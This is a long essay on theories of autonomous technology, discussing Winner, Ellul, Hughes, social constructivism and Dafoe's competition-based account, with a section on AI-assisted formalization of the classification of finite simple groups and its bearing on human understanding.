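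Large technical systems differ from other organizations in at least three ways. They take years to build, so managers commit money long before they know the demand. They are also hard for outsiders to understand, and people may depend on them every day. In 1974, when Consolidated Edison ran short of cash, New York State bought two of its unfinished power stations. NASA's budget had been shrinking for years by then, although its technology was at least as impressive. The most likely reason for the difference is that New Yorkers depended on electricity in their daily lives, and not on rockets.

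This suggests a narrower version of Winner's theory. Self-interest explains why organizations try to influence their own goals, and technology can help explain how often they succeed. They would succeed most often when the public can't go even a few days without the service and has no other supplier, and less often when people can go on living as before, as they could without the supersonic airliner.

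### Why no single centre takes over

Ellul expected the state to end up controlling technical systems. These systems need to connect with one another, as when engineers join separate electricity networks to reduce costs, and Ellul thought that only the state could coordinate the connections. A small elite of experts would then run the state, and politicians would just approve their choices.

Winner agreed that systems tend to grow and absorb their neighbours, but he thought Ellul had overlooked the stage just before a single centre took control. At that stage, several very large systems would exist, each run by people who had worked hard to control their surroundings. These people would have the motive and the power to resist central control. They might ask the state for money or favourable laws, but they would not let it manage their affairs. Winner therefore expected power to be spread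 among the large systems, with their managers making demands of the state rather than the reverse.

He did not base this on the research of his day, which had found that large organizations are often less centralized than they look. He thought the research was partly right, but he had no patience with writers who concluded from it that democracy was inevitable. He joked that during the French Revolution they would have invented a "self-storming Bastille".

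Electricity, which Ellul used as an example, fits both accounts. France nationalized most of its electricity industry in 1946 and put it under one state company, much as Ellul would have predicted. In the United States, companies connected their networks but mostly kept separate owners, as Winner would have predicted. The engineering was similar in the two countries, so the difference must be mainly political, a possibility that neither writer's account allows much for.

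The dispute led Winner to redefine technocracy. He called a society technocratic when its public decisions mostly respond to the requirements of systems it already has. The word usually means rule by technical experts, but researchers who had looked for such rulers had found mixed evidence, and Winner thought they were looking for the wrong thing. Under his definition, the people who make public decisions need no technical training. A senator who knows that a factory employs 10,000 people in her state, or a voter who wants the lights to stay on, can decide to support what the system requires without help from an engineer, and would probably consider that decision realistic.

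One of Winner's examples weakens his argument. In 1976 the public learned that the aircraft company Lockheed had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands. Winner remarked that nobody who had listened to the earlier debates would have guessed that the purchases were anything but a free public choice. That is true, but Lockheed would not have needed to bribe anyone if technical necessity had required those countries to buy its aircraft.

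Winner also claimed that whoever is in charge, capitalist or worker, will take roughly the same steps to maintain the same systems. His main evidence was the Soviet Union. In 1917 Lenin wrote that ordinary workers would take turns at administration, since anyone who could read, write and do simple arithmetic could handle the necessary accounting. In 1918 he called for Russia to study and adopt Frederick Taylor's scientific management. He expected the technology he took over from capitalism to help abolish the division of labour, but the factories kept their hierarchy under new owners. Winner admitted that war, economic crisis and the character of the leaders also mattered. These factors make the case hard to interpret, because a party that banned all opposition might not have given workers control of any kind of factory.

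Later Soviet history supports him better, although he did not discuss it. The industrial ministries often couldn't rely on one another for supplies, so they set up plants to make their own parts, even when this was wasteful. This is the extension of control that Winner described, and it happened without private owners or advertising. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev abolished most of these ministries and replaced them with regional councils, partly to break the habit. His successors brought the ministries back in 1965. Even one of the most centralized states had trouble controlling its ministries, though it could still abolish most of them for eight years.

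### The test Winner did not run

Winner suggested deciding between his theory and the tool-use view by calculating how much of the federal budget, or of each dollar that consumers spend, goes to ends that people chose independently, and how much goes to ends that the systems' own requirements produced. He said that this was not his purpose and moved on. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* reports a common complaint that philosophers in this field make testable claims but offer little evidence for them. It names Winner's book among the works whose picture of technological change critics have called empirically inadequate.

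The test would have been hard to carry out because it requires knowing, for example, what Congress would have spent on the space shuttle in 1975 if NASA had never asked, and accounts show only what it did spend. Even in the clearest case, some of the demand came from the public, since many taxpayers liked watching rockets.

A more practical test would follow organizations over time to see which ones survive the loss of their original purpose. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman did something close to this in a 1976 study, which found that of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 still existed fifty years later. Most of them did not run anything Winner would have called a large technical system. If Winner's theory explains more than the ordinary tendency of offices to stay open, agencies that do run such systems should be harder to close or redirect than the rest, especially when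 the public uses their services every day.

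## How complexity removes understanding and responsibility

In the seventh chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner described a failure in which nobody understands a technical system well enough to direct it. In his five patterns, by contrast, the managers know what they want, even when the public doesn't. Winner was using this failure to attack the oldest part of the tool-use view, the belief that people know best what they have made. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought geometry was certain because people draw the figures they reason about, and that political philosophy could be equally certain because people make the state.

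Hobbes imagined a single maker who could know the whole design in advance. Nobody can know a modern technical system that way, because millions of people have built it in pieces over many years.

### Relative ignorance

Winner argued that although humanity knows more than ever, each person's share of this knowledge is shrinking. He called this relative ignorance and measured it by how much of the available knowledge a person or organization does not understand. Suppose a specialist has read 100 of the 1,000 papers in her field. Twenty years later, she has read 200, but there are now 4,000. Her share has fallen from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, and the number of papers she hasn't read has risen from 900 to 3,800.

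The writer Arthur Koestler described modern man as an "urban barbarian" who uses taps and light switches but refuses to take an interest in how they work. Winner agreed that people do not understand the technology they use, but he thought Koestler was wrong to blame a lack of interest, because even people who are eager to learn have time for only a tiny part of what they would need to know.

Relative ignorance is a crude measure, because much of the available knowledge is repetitive or has no bearing on any decision a person faces. Better theories can also reduce what people have to learn. Physics students now learn four equations that cover what were once many separate findings about electricity and magnetism. Winner's argument needs a narrower claim, that people know a shrinking share of what matters for directing the systems they depend on. That claim is plausible, but counting papers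 doesn't establish it.

### Manifest and concealed complexity

Winner distinguished two ways in which a system can be too complex to understand. In the first, manifest social complexity, the parts are in plain view. A shopper could visit the farm, the warehouse and the lorry depot behind a loaf of bread, and someone at each could explain the work there. But there are too many such places, and too many connections between them, for anyone to comprehend the whole.

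Concealed electronic complexity arises when people transfer dealings of this kind to computers. Winner's examples were banking, travel reservations, factory management and the distribution of goods. When clerks handled a booking, someone had to attend to each step and could be asked about it. Once a computer handles it, customers see only the result. The complexity is harder to notice because no one comes across the intermediate steps day to day. It need not be harder to investigate, since computers keep records, often better ones than clerks kept.

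In both cases, people have to take it on faith that other specialists know what they are doing and that the parts fit together. Winner called this way of understanding "basically religious rather than scientific". That is unfair to most everyday trust, which rests on a good record. People trust airliners, for example, because they nearly always arrive safely.

A good record is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. A system with a one in a hundred chance of failing catastrophically each year has about a 74 per cent chance of running for thirty years without such a failure. Everyone who depends on it could reasonably feel safe, but they would learn very little about the danger from their experience.

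### The "soul" of technique

Winner used this gap in understanding to interpret Ellul's strangest sentences, such as the claim that technique "tolerates no judgment from without". He thought Ellul meant them partly literally, and was saying that the technical ensemble has a character, and possibly a spirit, distinct from any of its parts. Ellul's own position was more guarded, since he denied that the system has any intention.

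Winner offered sceptical readers another interpretation. He thought that "autonomous technology", in Ellul's grandest sense, stands for what people can't explain about technology. They experience complex technical events every day but can't make sense of them, so they talk as if technology had a life of its own. He compared the term to "soul", which people who don't believe in the soul sometimes treat as a name for whatever nobody can yet explain about human beings, and which they need less as physiology and psychology advance.

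Ignorance is a good explanation of why people talk as if technology were autonomous, but it doesn't explain why they can't control it. If the appearance of autonomy came only from ignorance, understanding a system would be enough to make that appearance go away. Yet a reindeer herder in Sevettijärvi could understand what snowmobiles were doing to the herds and still be unable to go back to skis. Winner did not think autonomy was only an appearance, so he had to show that ignorance makes people less able to act.

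### Whether access is enough

The obvious objection is that people don't need to understand technology as long as they have access to it. Nobody has to study electricity to turn on a waste disposal unit, or airline management to catch a flight. Ignorance may even give people time to travel, work and enjoy themselves in ways no earlier generation could.

Winner replied that these people, however busy, still only use technology that others design and run. He thought even the consumer movement wanted only products so good that buyers could stop caring how companies made them.

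He was too hard on the consumer movement. After Ralph Nader and others campaigned against dangerous cars, Congress passed a law in 1966 letting the government set safety standards, and manufacturers soon had to fit seat belts in every new car. Few of the voters who supported this could have designed a seat belt. They needed to know that people were dying unnecessarily, and they needed experts independent of the manufacturers.

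Elsewhere in the book, Winner came close to granting the objection. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Technology Is A License To Forget*, he wrote that the point of any invention is "to have something and have it over with", without having to learn or build it again. If so, forgetting how things work is a large part of what makes technology useful, and nobody could avoid forgetting entirely. The access objection therefore succeeds for ordinary use, but it is weaker when a system fails or when people must decide whether to build it at all, because access to the product does not help with either.

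### Whether anyone needs to see the whole

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that even the people in charge could manage without an overall view. In his theory of "disjointed incrementalism", officials consider only small changes from existing policy and need to understand only the decision in front of them. If one agency neglects something important, another will probably treat it as a major concern. Bargaining between these agencies can then protect the values of the whole society better than any attempt to understand everything at once.

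Winner compared this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own gain often benefit society without intending to. He asked why the hand should always be benevolent. He saw a "mischievous counterpart" in modern cities, for example, where technical improvements introduced one at a time seemed to cause as many problems as they solved.

Lindblom's theory works for many harms. A city's fire department will object to a street plan that blocks its engines, even if the planners have never thought about fires. The theory is least convincing when a harm comes from the relation between two agencies' work and neither agency has the job of examining that relation, as in the first of Winner's military examples.

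### How agency is lost

In the summer of 1966, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advised the Pentagon, concluded that the American bombing of North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Analysts had counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks that the bombs destroyed. But they had assessed the bombing and the war in the South separately, without systematically studying how one affected the other. The Pentagon therefore had plenty of accurate information but could not tell from it whether the policy was working, which resembles the absence of feedback that Ellul described.

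The study doesn't quite show that the system was incomprehensible, because the institute's experts worked out what was wrong within months. The government had their report in 1966 but continued the bombing campaign for more than two years, until 1968. Ignorance therefore explains the policy only up to the time of the report.

Winner's second example is Kaiser Wilhelm's attempt to stop a plan he had already set in motion. On 1 August 1914, the Kaiser ordered the German army to mobilize for a war on two fronts, beginning with an attack in the west. Just one of the army's forty corps needed 6,010 railway wagons in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. Later that day, the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the western advance. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the arrangements had taken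 a year to prepare and nobody could improvise new ones.

Moltke was probably wrong. Winner acknowledged that historical evidence suggests the plan could have been halted. The general in charge of the army's railways later wrote a book to show that he could have sent most of the armies east. The Kaiser did stop the division that was about to enter Luxembourg, and let it go ahead that night only after learning that Britain had made no such offer. So the system could still be controlled. But the Kaiser could not check what Moltke told him, and a false claim that something is impossible can restrain a ruler as effectively as a true one. The episode supports Winner's argument about ignorance better than his description of the system as unstoppable.

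Winner also argued that complexity makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. In the late 1960s a presidential panel that studied the Department of Defense often could not find out where in the Pentagon officials had made important decisions. When something goes wrong in such an organization, people close to the event can say they were following orders, and people further away can say they didn't know. Winner wrote that "everyone is safe except the victims". He thought officials could plan for this by arranging in advance not to receive damaging information, a practice known as plausible deniability.

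Winner's two most famous cases fit this argument poorly. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the trains that took Jews to the death camps, claimed at his trial in 1961 that he had been a small cog in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley's defence made a similar claim about the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968. But Eichmann knew where the trains were going, and Calley was in the village. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, understood what was happening well enough to land between the soldiers and some of the villagers. Both defendants used complexity as an excuse, though it had not kept them from knowing what they were doing, and the courts convicted them both. Winner's argument applies better higher up the chain of command. The army charged about two dozen men over My Lai, including senior officers, but convicted only Calley.

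The "electronic battlefield" in Indochina is a better example because its operators lacked information. They sat in air-conditioned trailers, sometimes hundreds of miles away, and judged targets from sensor signals. A seismic detector could not distinguish a truck full of weapons from a school bus. A retired general who had taken part in war games noticed that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to call for enormous firepower. Winner admitted that he knew of no rigorous study of this effect.

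Winner saw the same difficulty in computing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had written that a programmer may not fully understand what a program will do, and so does not deserve full credit or responsibility for it. Winner asked what would then prevent such a program from doing serious harm. He also doubted that teaching engineers ethics would help much if they then worked in organizations where nobody could act on it.

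Responsibility doesn't have to depend on tracing a decision to the person who understood it. Navies often dismiss a captain whose ship runs aground, even if he was asleep at the time. This rule may be harsh, but it gives captains a strong reason to find out what their crews are doing. It also preserves what Winner valued most in responsibility, its power to restrain people before they act.

Complexity can also shift blame onto the people least able to explain what happened, rather than make it disappear as Winner expected. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults made money seem to be missing from local branches. The people who ran the branches could not inspect the software, and courts convicted more than 900 of them before the scandal became widely known.

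### A tool for synthesis

Winner also considered the objection that better tools would soon allow people to understand complex systems as wholes. He had surveyed these tools, including systems analysis and artificial intelligence, and found that they performed particular tasks well but gave no one an intelligible picture of the whole.

Winner's main example was the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's attempt to reunite the sciences. Bertalanffy hoped that if researchers in different fields described their subjects with mathematical models, they would discover principles common to systems of every kind. He later complained that universities were teaching systems theory as one more narrow specialty. Winner concluded that systems theory had become another example of the specialization it was meant to overcome.

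Fifty years later, artificial intelligence is a much stronger candidate, and one of its recent achievements comes close to the problem Winner described. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how it produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them all.

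About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. It was a clear case of manifest complexity, since anyone could read the articles, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood the whole. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, write that the proof's history can shed light on trust and consensus, among other topics. Mathematicians had made some progress towards a synthesis by hand. Scientific American describes a 350-page overview by four of them, and Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, reported that a group was partway through rewriting the entire proof.

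Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. It exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant.

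The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that the agents were following a 1986 argument by John Walter, which relied on a certain family of groups being closed under an operation. A family is closed if the operation never leads out of it, just as adding two even numbers never gives an odd one. The agents found a group for which the operation did lead out of the family, so this step of Walter's argument was false. Axiom then consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. The mathematicians devised a new route based on a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976, and Axiom's system proved the new theorem this route required.

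### Reliability and understanding

The check made the proof more reliable. Before it, anyone who used the classification had to trust about 100 authors and the colleagues who had reviewed their work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues now report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the part of the program that verifies proofs, has checked every logical step. A sceptic still has to trust the kernel and make sure that the theorem as written in Lean means what mathematicians intend, but these are far fewer things to trust, and other people can inspect them.

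People can find out that the proof is correct without learning why. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take more than four years. Although the code is public, the proof has, for practical purposes, moved from manifest complexity to something very like concealed complexity.

Many mathematicians think this leaves out what they most want from a proof. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard welcomed a similar machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem but wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" mathematically from it, since hardly anyone had doubted the theorem. He planned to continue his own project, which includes a document to help people explore a more modern proof. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible,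 so a reader can in principle check one without trusting anybody. The human proof of the classification already fell short of that standard, though, because in practice no reader could check all of it.

The Axiom project did improve human understanding in places. Group theorists now know where Walter's argument fails and have a new theorem that gets around the failure. This may be partly because people who understood the old proof were still available to help repair it. Solomon's theory was fifty years old, and an organization that relied entirely on the machine check would eventually have no one like Solomon to ask.

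One practical test of understanding is whether people can change something without breaking it. Letovsky, who once studied programmers by recording what they said aloud as they maintained software, hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that mathematicians can learn from how people come to understand programs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode that suggests some AI-written proofs do badly on this test. A company had used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions. The mathematicians already working on the eight-dimensional case tried to clean up the code, then decided it was better to throw it away and start again, still with a great deal of help from AI. But the paper also names AI results that contributed to understanding and that other mathematicians built on, including work on the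 zeros of the Riemann zeta function. So the loss of understanding isn't inevitable, and depends partly on whether anyone works to make a result readable.

People could also leave the understanding to AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that if mathematicians grasped the new ideas in a large collection of AI-written papers, they could use them to do many new things. He saw this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to understand and apply the ideas as well. That alternative is the access objection applied to knowledge. Mathematicians would get their answers but have much less say in which questions were worth asking next.

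Most of the systems that worried Winner also have nothing as exact as a theorem to check. A proof assistant could not have determined whether bombing bridges was weakening North Vietnam's will to fight. A modern AI system might have processed all the Pentagon's reports and detected within a day that nobody was connecting the two halves of the war. But human experts gave the Pentagon that conclusion in 1966, and the bombing continued.

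## The historians' objection and competition as the missing cause

Ellul, Mumford and Winner wrote mostly about technologies that were already established. Historians and sociologists who study the years before a design becomes established usually find several designs on sale, people arguing about them, and nobody who can tell which will last. If that is typical, technology follows no fixed path, and the first of the thesis's three claims, that technology changes by its own logic, is wrong.

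Pinch and Bijker (1984) gave this objection its best-known form in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. Their approach, social constructivism, explains technologies by the choices and disputes of the groups involved. It borrows a rule from the sociology of science, that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, a sociologist shouldn't explain belief in X-rays by the fact that they exist while looking for prejudice behind belief in N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that a French physicist announced in 1903. Similarly, a historian of technology can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because the people involved often disagreed about what counted as working.

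### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker's main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual machine in Britain was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn. A 54-inch wheel covered about 4.3 metres per turn. The rider sat almost on top of the wheel and could go over the handlebars if he hit a stone.

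*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups whose views mattered, including producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists", who wanted bicycles off the road. Athletic young men liked the danger of the high-wheeled Ordinary because it let them show off. Most women could hardly ride it in a long skirt, and many older men thought it was too risky. Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretative flexibility" to describe how the same bicycle could be a splendid machine to one group and a dangerous one to another, without either group being mistaken about how it handled.

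Different complaints led to different remedies. Some manufacturers sold tricycles. Others put the small wheel in front, or lowered the seat and drove the big wheel with levers. In 1879 Harry Lawson patented a bicycle with a chain to the back wheel. A chain can turn the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, so a 27-inch wheel takes the rider as far per turn as a 54-inch wheel driven directly by the pedals. This removed the technical reason for the high wheel, yet Lawson's machine sold badly and riders went on buying Ordinaries for years. The Rover of 1885, also chain-driven, sold much better.

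The air tyre succeeded even less directly. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, introduced it in 1888 as what he thought was the best answer to vibration. According to *The Social Construction*, engineers found it impractical, others found it ugly, and sporting cyclists weren't concerned about vibration. The sporting cyclists changed their minds when riders with air tyres began winning races. The tyre succeeded because people came to see it as the answer to a different problem, how to go faster. Pinch and Bijker called the end of such a dispute "closure". They also described rhetorical closure, in which advertisers simply announce that the problem is solved, as the makers of one lower-wheeled bicycle did when they called it almost absolutely safe. After 1898, people took the diamond-shaped frame, the chain and the air tyre for granted as "the" bicycle.

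Closure need not be permanent. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* frames the constructivist question as how one of several artefacts came to be perceived as "the bicycle" while people abandoned the rest. The mountain bike reopened that question after some eighty years. In the 1970s some Californians fitted old, heavy bicycles with better brakes and gears to ride them down mountains, and manufacturers were soon selling a new kind of bicycle.

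The cycle historian Nick Clayton disputed details of the original story in 2002, arguing that Pinch and Bijker had relied on unreliable secondary histories. But their general point is good and doesn't depend on every date being right. Nobody could have deduced the modern bicycle from the state of engineering in 1879, even though all its main parts except the air tyre were available.

The tyre episode also shows the effect of competition, which constructivists made little of. Anyone could see who crossed the line first, so no group had to agree that air tyres were faster. Once some racers had them, the others had to adopt them or lose. The groups had plenty of room to disagree about comfort and looks, but people who raced had very little room to disagree about speed.

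### Winner's reply

Winner answered the constructivists in his 1993 paper *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He accepted that looking inside the black box of technology was worthwhile, but complained that constructivists overlooked the people excluded from the design process and took almost no interest in a design's consequences once it was in use.

An example from his 1980 essay shows why both omissions matter. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, along with tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machines cost more than $50,000 each, so only large growers could afford them. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. A constructivist could write a good history of the negotiations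 between the engineers, the plant breeders and the large growers, but the farmworkers might hardly appear in it because they took no part.

The constructivist method makes this omission likely. Researchers find the relevant groups by looking for people who talk about the artefact in the same way, but people whom nobody consulted leave few records. A careful researcher could still look for them. The method's neglect of power is harder to repair, because a list of groups doesn't show which of them could impose its view. Klein and Kleinman made a similar criticism in *The Social Construction of Technology*, and proposed adding ideas from organizational sociology and political economy to explain why some groups have more influence than others.

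Winner also thought, less fairly, that constructivists could not criticize anything because they refused to judge between interpretations. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* replies that he misunderstood both the kind of relativism involved and how judgement relates to action. A historian can decline to assume that the tomato harvester succeeded because it was the best machine, and still think that the university treated farmworkers badly. Declining to assume this makes it easier to criticize the university, because it implies that the university could have built something else.

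The two sides were partly answering different questions. Pinch and Bijker asked where designs come from, and Winner asked how those designs affect people afterwards. A technology could have an entirely contingent origin and still dominate everyone who comes later, as long as something keeps it in place.

### Momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he thought social pressures and constraints shape the course of technology, along with what the science makes possible. He didn't think that technology drives itself, or that inventors and scientists alone drive it. But he also thought that a large system acquires "momentum" as it grows, which keeps it in place. The system comes to include expensive equipment,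 people trained to run it, and companies, courses and regulations based on the assumption that the system will continue.

Suppose a firm owns an old power station that costs 6p per unit of electricity to run. Building it cost another 4p a unit, but the firm has already spent that money. A new type of station would cost 4p a unit to run and 4p to build. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new type, because it costs 8p a unit in total rather than 10p. The firm that owns the old station compares 8p with 6p, so it has good reason to keep what it has.

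In a large system, this effect often outlasts the old station, because the parts wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever remains. A company that replaces a transformer this year has to match the cables it laid ten years ago.

Trained staff can be as hard to set aside as equipment. Hughes's best example was the German chemical company BASF, which learned to make ammonia at very high pressure just before the First World War and built huge plants during it. After the war, the company had engineers with a rare skill and less work for them. They applied it to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s imported petrol was much cheaper, and IG Farben, the combine BASF had joined, was losing money on the petrol it made. In December 1933 the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel that no blockade could cut off, guaranteed the company a price for its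 petrol. Hughes argued that the company's investment in people and plant made this offer very attractive, which seems right. He did not claim that high-pressure chemistry made the company cooperate with Hitler.

Winner had explained the growth of large systems by their managers' wish to control whatever the systems depend on. *Momentum* adds a technical reason. Electricity companies save money by serving a wide area in which demand peaks at different times. If factories need 10 megawatts by day and 2 in the evening, while homes need 2 by day and 9 in the evening, two separate companies must build 19 megawatts of capacity between them, but a single company serving both needs only 12.

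Momentum fits Hughes's evidence better than autonomy does, because it allows for people shaping a system fairly easily when it is young and only with difficulty as it ages. The concept also allows old systems to change. Geels, in *Transformations of large technical systems*, notes that most research in this field stops once a system has gained momentum, and he uses the Dutch motorways from 1950 to 2000 to study how people overcome it. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add later phases in which mature systems are open to dispute and may shrink.

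Momentum can explain why a society keeps a technology it already has, but not why societies with quite different histories end up with such similar technologies. Britain, Germany and Japan all had railways, rifles and power stations by 1900, although Japan had invested in none of them fifty years earlier.

### Close studies and long histories

By 2015, "technological determinism" had become something of an insult. That year, in *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on the governance of AI, examined how scholars used the term. He took the 20 references to it that Google Scholar ranked highest in each of three leading technology studies journals. Of these 60 references, 25 contained an explicit judgement of determinism, and 19 of those judgements (76 per cent) were critical.

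This is decent evidence that the label was unpopular, but weaker evidence that the view was. Someone who thinks military needs drove the development of computers is unlikely to call herself a determinist if she knows how her colleagues use the word, so a search for the phrase will tend to miss her.

Dafoe proposed treating determinism as a matter of degree. A claim counts as determinist if it puts more emphasis than its rivals on technology's own logic and its power to shape society, so an argument against the most extreme version does not necessarily refute the others. This is a sensible change, because refuting the extreme version had made it too easy to ignore more modest ones.

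He also thought that both sides could be right about what they studied, since people can make different choices and still arrive at the same overall result. A researcher who follows one invention for ten years reads letters and minutes and finds people making choices. One who compares many societies over several centuries finds the same technologies appearing repeatedly. The historian Thomas Misa had noticed this difference in the 1980s.

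Each method also has a bias. Historians favor disputes because disputes leave plenty of documents, and they seldom write at length about innovations that everyone adopted without comment. Long histories tend to start from the technologies that survived, which makes the route to them look straighter than it was. So the difference in scale can't settle the matter by itself. A long-run pattern also needs a causal explanation, which Dafoe admitted determinism had lacked.

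### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe's proposed cause was competition, and he called the theory military-economic adaptationism. It works as follows:

1. Different groups, such as states, firms or tribes, adopt different technologies and ways of organizing themselves. They may do so for any reason, including religion, taste or accident.
2. Some of these choices bring a group more wealth or more military force than others do.
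3. Groups with more wealth and force grow, win wars and take over markets or land.
4. Other groups see this happening and copy the successful choices, or else they lose ground.
5. After enough time, most people and resources belong to groups that have made the choices that bring wealth and force, whatever anyone originally wanted.

People choose at every step, though they may choose freely at the first and reluctantly at the fourth. The theory doesn't require a single best method that everyone recognizes, as Ellul's automatism did, or even that leaders understand why their choice succeeded. It also explains the penalty for refusal that Ellul assumed. A ruler who dislikes rifles can refuse them, but a neighbouring ruler who accepts them may then be able to override that decision by force. Mumford's calm president, who would like to give up nuclear weapons, faces the same difficulty.

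Dafoe treated this as a special case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which people produce variants and something, not necessarily war or trade, selects among them. Mild versions of constructivism are other special cases. In the bicycle's early years, riders' tastes largely determined which designs survived, and since tastes differed, several did. The range of designs narrowed when speed in races began to matter more.

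If the theory is right, technology does tend to develop in a direction that nobody chose and that people have trouble resisting, as the autonomous technology thesis holds, but the cause is competition rather than anything inside technology. Competition would shape tax systems, military drill and schooling in the same way, since these also help a state to win. To find out whether a society could refuse a technology, one would have to look first at the society's rivals and then at the technology itself.

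A theory of this kind can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a technology was advantageous is that it spread, then "advantageous technologies spread" is true whatever happens, and Oberdiek's complaint that Ellul could explain any outcome applies to Dafoe as well. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure the advantage before the contest, or at least separately from it. This is often possible for weapons, since anyone can test how far a rifle shoots, but it is much harder for something like a school curriculum. A researcher should also be able to say what would count against the theory. For example, it would be evidence against it if states under constant threat of invasion were no more alike in their weapons than in practices with little effect on their defense, such as cooking.

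### An illustration with growth rates

A small advantage can have a large effect if it lasts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that groups which adopt some new technology start with 1 per cent of the world's resources, that their resources grow 5 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, and that nobody copies them or goes to war.

The adopters start with 1 unit for every 99 that the others hold. This ratio rises by 5 per cent a year. After 100 years the adopters have about 131.5 units for every 99, or 57 per cent of the total. The table gives their share for this advantage and for two smaller ones.

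| Years | 5% advantage | 1% advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 10.4% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 57% | 2.7% | 1% |
| 200 | 99.4% | 6.9% | 1% |

In this example nobody changes their mind. The groups that rejected the technology may go on rejecting it for two centuries, and all of them may grow richer, but they still end up with less than 1 per cent of the world's resources. A historian who studied any one of these groups would find free decisions made for good local reasons, even though the overall outcome would look inevitable to a historian who studied the totals.

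With an advantage of 5 per cent a year, the adopters pass half of all resources in about 94 years, but with 1 per cent they need about 460. The smaller advantage would hardly be noticeable over any period that a government plans for.

Real technologies can spread faster than in this calculation, within a decade or two, through copying and conquest. But hardly any technology gives its first users a constant lead for 200 years, partly because others copy it. The calculation shows only that selection can produce a strong pattern without anybody intending it, and that it produces none where there is no advantage.

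### Japan and its guns

Japan is Dafoe's most striking case, because competition was intense, almost disappeared, and then returned. In the familiar version, the Japanese took up firearms after Portuguese travellers brought them in 1543, used them in large numbers in their civil wars, and then gave them up under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of a unified and secluded country from 1603. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan could not resist, and after 1868 the reformers of the Meiji period rapidly built a modern army and modern industry.

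The claim that the Japanese gave up guns comes from Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, who wrote in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that they stopped using them for more than 200 years after 1637. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that historians of Japan have rejected this since the 1980s. Villagers used guns to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. In 1641 a lord counted 2,173 guns in villagers' hands in the main parts of his domain, up from 1,630 seven years before. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. In practice, the 1588 order that told villagers to hand over their weapons mostly regulated who could carry swords, which marked a person's class.

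Enomoto also explains why so many guns did so little harm. The government punished private violence severely, villages kept track of who had a gun and could refuse permission, and lords and villagers had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they normally fired them only as signals.

So Japan did not refuse guns for two centuries, and it is a poor example for anyone who hopes that a society can simply decide to give up a weapon. But the corrected history still fits Dafoe's theory, arguably better than before. The Japanese kept guns on farms, where they were useful, and stopped improving them for war once they had become useless there. Flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, were known in Japan from 1643 but remained gifts and curiosities. Sakai, one of the main centres of production, had 67 gunsmiths in 1695 and about 20 in 1715.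 Official limits on making and selling guns contributed to this decline, but such limits would have been very risky for a government that faced a dangerous neighbour.

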